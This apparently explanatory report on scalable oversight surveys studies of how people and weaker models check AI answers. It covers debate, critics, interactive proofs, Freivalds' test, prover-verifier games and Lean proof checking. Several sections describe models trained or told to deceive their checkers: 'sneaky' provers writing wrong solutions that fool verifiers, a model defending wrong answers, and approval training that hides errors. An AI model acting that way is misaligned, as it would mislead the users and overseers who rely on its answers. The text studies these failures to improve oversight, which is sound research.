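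The last column below shows how strongly a reader's agreement would indicate whether ChatGPT's verdict is correct. It is calculated from the other two columns and ChatGPT's 78% accuracy. People who saw no verdict count as agreeing if they reached the same conclusion as ChatGPT.

| Help | Reader right, when ChatGPT was right | Reader right, when ChatGPT was wrong | ChatGPT right, if the reader agreed |
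|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 81% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 86% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 83% |
| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% | 84% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 85% |

Readers of the explanations approved 87% of ChatGPT's correct verdicts and 65% of its wrong ones, close to the 90% and 60% in the running example. Their approval raised the probability that ChatGPT was right by only about five points. So a company that wants to use users' judgments to check its system would learn more from users who read sources than from those who read the system's own explanation, even though both groups are equally accurate on average. But the differences between the kinds of help are small, and each group had only 16 people.

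Showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance but made them less accurate when its ordinary explanation would have been right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth in its argument against the claim, but in its argument for the claim it wrote that Wikipedia ranked him third. Readers who didn't know the answer had to choose between two confident statements about the same source, and some chose wrongly.

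People who caught a wrong explanation mostly did so because it contradicted itself. Newer models contradict themselves less than GPT-3.5 does. Their explanations are right more often, but readers may have fewer clues when one is wrong.

### Critique and debate

A helper can criticize an answer instead of explaining it. In critique, a model looks for faults in an answer and shows them to the judge. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that people can recognize a flaw once a model points it out, even if they could not have found it themselves. If false answers are also harder to defend than true ones, the debater with the true answer should usually win.

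Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In most experiments the model has to defend the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), which proposes a way to check answers with a proven limit on errors, points out that users normally review one model's answer, as in consultancy.

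*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the most encouraging results for debate. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read but the models could. The models could also quote from the stories, and software marked each quotation that matched the text. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 60% of the time without help, 78% with a consultant and 88% with a debate. For model judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

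Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince. When the judges were models, their verdicts became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Training a single model to win approval resembles making a consultant more persuasive. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, and in this experiment the side with the right answer benefited more.

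The set-up suited debate because the judges lacked information and the debaters could supply verified pieces of it. Without the quotation check, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. Kenton and colleagues then tried nine tasks, including mathematics, science and logic, with models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was slightly better or no better than letting the judge answer alone. When the task involved a hidden article, judges who were instead given the article to read did best.

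Much of the benefit in the story experiment therefore probably came from seeing the right passages. That can still be valuable. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a 60-page lease is in much the same position as the judges who couldn't read the story. Users have less to gain when the whole problem, such as a puzzle or a short program, is on the screen.

Debate may also help people give up a false belief. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. The experimenters arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With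 a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement after debate is large, but 57.6% is not far above a coin toss. Combining several people's choices, with some weighted more than others, gave a higher accuracy of 65.3% after the debate, up from 45.8% before it. With models as judges, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall was not quite statistically significant.

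By contrast, debate did not help the crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences. Jain and colleagues showed one group two complete fact-checks, one calling the sentence accurate and the other calling it inaccurate. People in this group were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than people without help. They had at least twice as much text to read as any other group and may have ignored it.

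### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when an opponent is useful. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic, played by the same model, then agreed or disagreed and explained why. A weaker model, which could see the whole problem, judged whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree, so neither side had to defend an answer it would have rejected. The study compared this setup with a consultancy, in which the judge heard only from the model that had written the solution.

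The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairings of models, where the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and the judge rejected about as many correct solutions as before. In the running example, with 70% of answers correct and t at 90%, lowering f from 60% to 50% would raise the probability that an approved answer is correct from 78% to 81%.

In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judges did less checking of their own once they had a critic. One of these judges, a small open model from OpenAI, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed from consultancy, but in only 16%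 to 31% of those with a critic. Because the same two pairings lacked both conditions, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit of a full debate, so a company could show users one short objection instead.

However, all these judges were models, not users. Models can work through a program line by line in seconds, and the successful judges nearly always did so. Users often won't check this carefully. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked on a source. A user who accepts every objection without checking it can be no more accurate than the critic. Even the judges in the successful pairings scored within about three points of the critic, so a company could have used the critic's verdicts directly with nearly the same results. The people who checked Gemini's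 difficult sentences contributed more, because they were better than the AI on the cases they received.

### When the helper misses the flaw

An objection is useful only if the helper finds the real fault. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can find planted flaws in plans for machine-learning experiments. It paired designs from published papers with copies that each had one serious flaw, usually made by changing about 2% of the text. Models saw each pair twice, once in each order, and chose the sounder design each time. The best models chose correctly both times for about 78% to 79% of the 1,858 pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%.

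Users seldom have a sound version of an answer to compare with a flawed one. The task was harder when the models scored each design separately. Opus 5 was again the best, but it scored the original higher than the flawed copy in only 68.8% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Models often preferred flawed designs that looked specific, transparent or conventional. In one case, a model detected that information was leaking into an experiment, but treated the plan's disclosure of the leak as a strength. People make similar mistakes, as described earlier, and model judges can also overlook real fixes.

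The test may understate what models can do. The researchers removed many pairs that models found easy, and estimate from a human review that only 86% of the remaining pairs are valid. Two models also improved when the researchers told them that one design contained a flaw. A helper may therefore do better if a company asks it to look for faults rather than give an overall opinion. However, it might invent faults, which Elasky and colleagues note that model critics sometimes do.

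A helper is more useful if it catches errors that users miss. Suppose a critic objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and users reject every answer it objects to and judge the rest as in the running example. If the critic's errors are unrelated to the users' errors, f falls to 24% and t to 81%, and an approved answer is correct 89% of the time instead of 78%. If the critic's 60% instead includes all the wrong answers that users would have rejected anyway, f falls only to 40%, and an approved answer is correct 83% of the time.

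Training could make this overlap worse. If a company rewards a model for answers that survive both the critic and the user, the remaining mistakes will increasingly be ones that neither can detect. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adds that evidence from similar models tends to share errors, and that existing methods such as debate have no good way to account for this.

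Help may also stop working if the system under review becomes much more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tested models of different strengths in four games where one tries to keep the other in check. It used the results to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 rating points, at which visitors to Chatbot Arena would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. Even with models of intermediate strength to help bridge the gap, the estimated success rate was about 52% in debate and 9% to 14% in the other three games, which included finding malicious code. The rates fell further as the stronger model improved.

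These estimates come from games between models, so they don't predict how often a person with a good assistant would fail. They do suggest that a helper that works today may not be good enough for the next system, and that results depend heavily on the method of oversight.

### How much time users would accept

The participants in these studies had more time and motivation than most users. Khan and colleagues trained 30 people, kept the best 21 and collected over a thousand hours of their work. The crowdworkers who checked Gemini's sentences were also paid, but judged only about 25 sentences an hour without help in the first wave, and 13 to 15 an hour in later waves. Every kind of help in the second wave made people slower, and evidence slowed them more than most, perhaps because they opened the linked pages.

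Ordinary users would have to do this work without pay, in the middle of another task. As described earlier, fewer than one in a hundred chatbot answers gets even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. None of these studies tested how many users would read evidence or an objection if they were free to ignore it.

A company could ask users to check less by highlighting only the doubtful sentences. The AI fact-checker had low confidence in 280 of the 1,918 sentences, or about 15%. At that rate, an answer with ten factual sentences would contain one or two doubtful ones, and checking them would take about six minutes instead of more than forty. Someone about to take a medicine might spend six minutes checking, but someone curious about a film probably wouldn't. The few who did check would tend to have the most at stake, so their verdicts would not represent all users.

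ChatGPT's explanations cut the time people spent on each claim by more than half compared with passages. Saving time this way can be risky, because it came mostly from giving people a conclusion they could adopt. A quotation beside each doubtful sentence might be quick enough to read and still leave the decision to the user, but it would need testing with people who aren't paid to look at it.

The company could instead pay people to do the checking. In the DeepMind study, the crowdworkers who saw the evidence judged about 67 more of the 280 difficult sentences correctly than the AI did alone. At about five judgements per sentence and 15 an hour, each additional correct verdict took well over an hour of paid work. That might be worth paying for in an audit sample of a few hundred answers. But about 9% of the final verdicts were still wrong, and a company that used them as its answer key would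 carry those errors into its estimate of the system's accuracy.

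## Checks with a known chance of catching an error

When users judge an answer by reading it, nobody knows how often they miss errors until someone audits their verdicts. Interactive proofs, a method from computer science, avoid this problem. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier picks its questions partly at random, so that a false claim has a known chance of failing each check, whatever the prover answers. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) applies the idea to AI, with a powerful model as the prover and a weaker model or a person as the verifier. Unlike debate, this doesn't require one of two models to argue for the truth.

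*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) defines the soundness error as the chance of accepting a false claim even when the prover does its best to deceive, and the completeness error as the chance of rejecting an honest proof of a true claim. A known soundness error limits the false approval rate, f, even if a model is trained to be more convincing.

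Repeating a check quickly lowers the maximum chance that a false claim will pass. If a false claim has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing each check, it has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) repeats checks in this way, and the six families of protocols in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* would each accept a false claim less than once in eight million attempts. However, the verifiers in these protocols are programs that carry out every check correctly, while people make mistakes.

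### Checking a conference schedule

In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc analyze the case where the verifier is a person. In their main example, a language model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organizer lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as that a speaker named Lee is not in two sessions at once. In each round, the organizer draws one requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organizer accepts the schedule after enough checks pass, and rejects it if any check fails or time runs out first.

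The organizer checks for conflicts by comparing the recorded times, so the model's reply can't change the result. For example, the check fails if Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15.

Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates five of them. Each random check has a 75% chance of missing the violations, and 11 checks have a 4.2% chance of missing them all (0.75¹¹). If the schedule violates only one requirement, the organizer needs 59 random checks to bring that chance below 5%. Many of those checks repeat requirements that have already passed, so it is better to check all 20 once.

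The organizer doesn't know how many requirements the schedule violates. Eleven passes are good evidence that it violates fewer than a quarter of them, but not that it violates none.

To allow for human error, let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and c the lowest chance that the organizer executes a check correctly. A false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

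1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which every botched check counts as a pass. A true claim passes n checks with a probability of at least

(ac)ⁿ,

where a is the lowest chance that the model supplies adequate records. If the organizer is 98% reliable and the model always supplies the right records, the results are:

| Review | Violations | False schedule accepted, with no human error | False schedule accepted, with 98% reliability | Correct schedule accepted, with 98% reliability |
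|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 random checks | 5 of 20 | 4.2% | At most 4.5% | At least 80% |
| 59 random checks | 1 of 20 | 4.8% | At most 5.2% | At least 30% |
| All 20 requirements, once each | 1 of 20 | 0% | At most 2% | At least 67% |

More checks catch more false claims, but a true claim is also more likely to fail one because of a mistake. If the model cites the wrong records in one answer out of 100, the 80% in the first row falls to 72%.

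Suppose 70% of the model's schedules are correct and the organizer checks every requirement once. An accepted schedule then has about a 99% chance of being correct, compared with 78% for an answer with a thumbs-up in the running example. However, the organizer may reject up to a third of the correct schedules, and a rejection means only that the review did not confirm the schedule.

Random checks are much less practical for longer lists. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc consider a schedule of ten sessions with 100 requirements and an organizer who is 90% reliable. To keep the chance of accepting an incorrect schedule below 5%, the organizer would have to require 332 passed checks in a row, and even a correct schedule would almost never pass that many.

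The organizer can also follow hunches, such as asking about a speaker whose times look suspicious, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check. Only the random checks come with a guarantee, so the number of passes required rises to 1,663 if a fifth of the checks are random.

The guarantee covers one review of one fixed answer. If the model keeps submitting new wrong schedules, and each has a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of the first ten is accepted is 40%. The organizer's reliability figure must also hold for whatever the model writes, including a truthful reply laid out so confusingly that the organizer misreads it. An average from a study of other people checking other answers would not establish that.

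### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

A single conflict in a schedule is hard to catch with random checks because it affects only one requirement. Some tests are designed so that any error, however small, makes at least half of the possible checks fail. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc use one that Freivalds published in 1977 for checking the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers.

Suppose a model gives C as the product of matrices A and B. The user makes a list t of random zeros and ones, multiplies B by t and then A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by t. If C is correct, the two results always agree.

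For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (2, 0) and (1, 3). Their product has the rows (4, 6) and (10, 12), but the model gives the last number as 13.

| Random list t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (6, 12) | (6, 13) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (10, 22) | (10, 23) | Fail |

The wrong number is in the second column, so it affects the result whenever the second entry of t is 1, which happens half the time. Several wrong numbers could cancel each other out, but not for every t. If a column contains an error, changing its entry of t from 0 to 1 while keeping the others fixed changes the errors' combined effect, so they can't cancel in both cases. The chance of missing them is therefore at most 1 in 2, and ten independent tests reduce it to less than 1 in 1,000.

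Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while each test takes at most three million.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc calculate when a series of small checks is safer than one complete check. In their example with 20-by-20 matrices, a person who multiplies the matrices directly makes a mistake in about 6.2% of attempts, which exceeds a 5% limit on accepting wrong products. A person who runs five Freivalds tests instead accepts a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. However, they assumed these reliability figures for illustration, and direct multiplication would also meet the 5% limit if it were half as demanding.

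### Simulations with models instead of people

Nobody has yet tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably. In the paper's simulations, one language model answered multiple-choice questions, and another questioned it before accepting or rejecting the answer. Most of the runs come from an earlier paper, *Trust but Verify* (2026). The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. Here an answer counts as accepted only if the answering model never changed it.

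| Test | Answering model and verifier | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | Correct, if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 94% |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | 97% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 15% |
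| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 59% |

The two Claude models did well on the first test, but on the harder one the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than correct ones. *Trust but Verify* attributes this to the verifier's lack of knowledge. In the later paper, this is only one possible explanation.

In two further experiments, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to each GPQA question. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, and 9% when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. These low rates apply only to these two kinds of deception. The verifiers chose their own questions instead of running checks with a known chance of exposing an error, so the simulations don't test the guarantees.

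### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and Chen (2024) did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They trained small verifier models to predict whether a solution was correct, "helpful" models to write correct solutions that the verifiers would accept, and "sneaky" models to write wrong solutions that would fool them. Repeated rounds of this training made the verifiers harder to fool and the helpful models more accurate.

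During training, people became more accurate at checking the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at checking the sneaky model's. The sneaky model's errors became harder to see, much like those of the models that Wen and colleagues trained for approval. A company would release only the helpful model, but it would have to be sure that this model had not also learned to be sneaky.

The helpful model was also less accurate than a model trained only to be correct. This loss of accuracy is called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. A solver learns only to be correct, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a checkable form without changing the answer. If the translation is faithful, it keeps any error in the solution and makes that error easier to find.

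This training can make people better checkers on average, but it gives no known chance of catching an error in any particular solution.

### Computer-checked proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians now have a much stronger check for AI's answers in formal proofs, where a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. The most popular software for this among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. A person can run Lean without understanding the proof, and writing persuasively doesn't help an AI get a false proof accepted.

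Writing formal proofs used to be too slow for everyday research. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took around 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can now have their papers checked.

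On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, with reported progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on its construction.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. If someone had formalized the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected the step that depended on the wrong sign. Three withdrawals in one day don't show how many of the other manuscripts without Lean code contain errors, because people had barely started reading them.

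Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result. The Xena Project counts 290 theorems with code in the release, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

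### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. The Xena Project gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The Lean version is false because it allows a, b and c to be any natural number, which in Lean includes zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

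People would notice that mistake when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. A university lecture, *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, starts from the claim that every prime number above 2 is odd. Its faulty version is that if p is prime and p equals 4, then p is odd. Lean accepts a proof of this because no prime equals 4, so the statement never applies.

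These examples take seconds to read, but some statements are very long. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, in Lean. Checking that the formal statement is right would mean reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project's author had not met anyone who claimed to have done so carefully, and thinks the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is reasonable evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem false, but much weaker evidence against one that makes it too easy to prove.

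Descriptions of a proof can also overstate what it proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports the website's review of its own 26 Lean files. Six independent versions of Lean's proof checker accepted every file, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

Checking a formal proof also doesn't verify the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI that must produce a proof Lean accepts can replace a faulty step with a different argument. The theorem is still proved if its formal statement is right, but a student learning the written argument can't rely on Lean's check of the formal one.

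Proof checkers can contain errors too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that a week-old version of a separately written checker also accepted it, because of a different bug. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

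Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and users can run a proof through all of them. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one has been proved consistent, meaning that it can't accept contradictory results. That proof covers the checker's design but not every program needed to run it. These checkers make false acceptance much less likely, but all of them would accept the statement about a prime that equals 4.

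### Which everyday questions allow such checks

A user can get a similar guarantee for an everyday question only if the question has a definite right answer, the user has reliable records or an exact calculation to check the system's answer against, and every possible error has a known chance of showing up in a check the user can carry out.

| Question | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
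|---|---|---|
| Does this timetable suit everyone? | Compare it with their calendars | Whether the calendars are up to date |
| Do these expenses match the receipts? | Compare randomly chosen entries | A few wrong entries |
| Are these quotations in the book? | Look them up | Whether the book is right |
| Does this program always work? | Run it on some inputs | Errors on other inputs |
| Is this diagnosis right? | None with a known chance of exposing an error | Everything |
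| Which job should I take? | None, because no record settles it | Everything |

Random checks work best when a few errors don't matter. If an accountant draws 59 entries at random from a long expense report and all of them match the receipts, the accountant can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the entries are wrong. That may be good enough for expenses, but not for a conference schedule, which a single conflict can ruin.

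Programs are a borderline case for such checks. If a program fails on one input in a million, a thousand random tests have only a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. A formal proof could cover every input, but someone would first have to state exactly what the program should do.

Many everyday answers are even less suited to these checks because they make no factual claims. A factual claim, too, may lack a complete set of records to check it against. A user who asks why an empire fell can look up dates and names, but can't draw a random check that is guaranteed some chance of exposing a wrong explanation.
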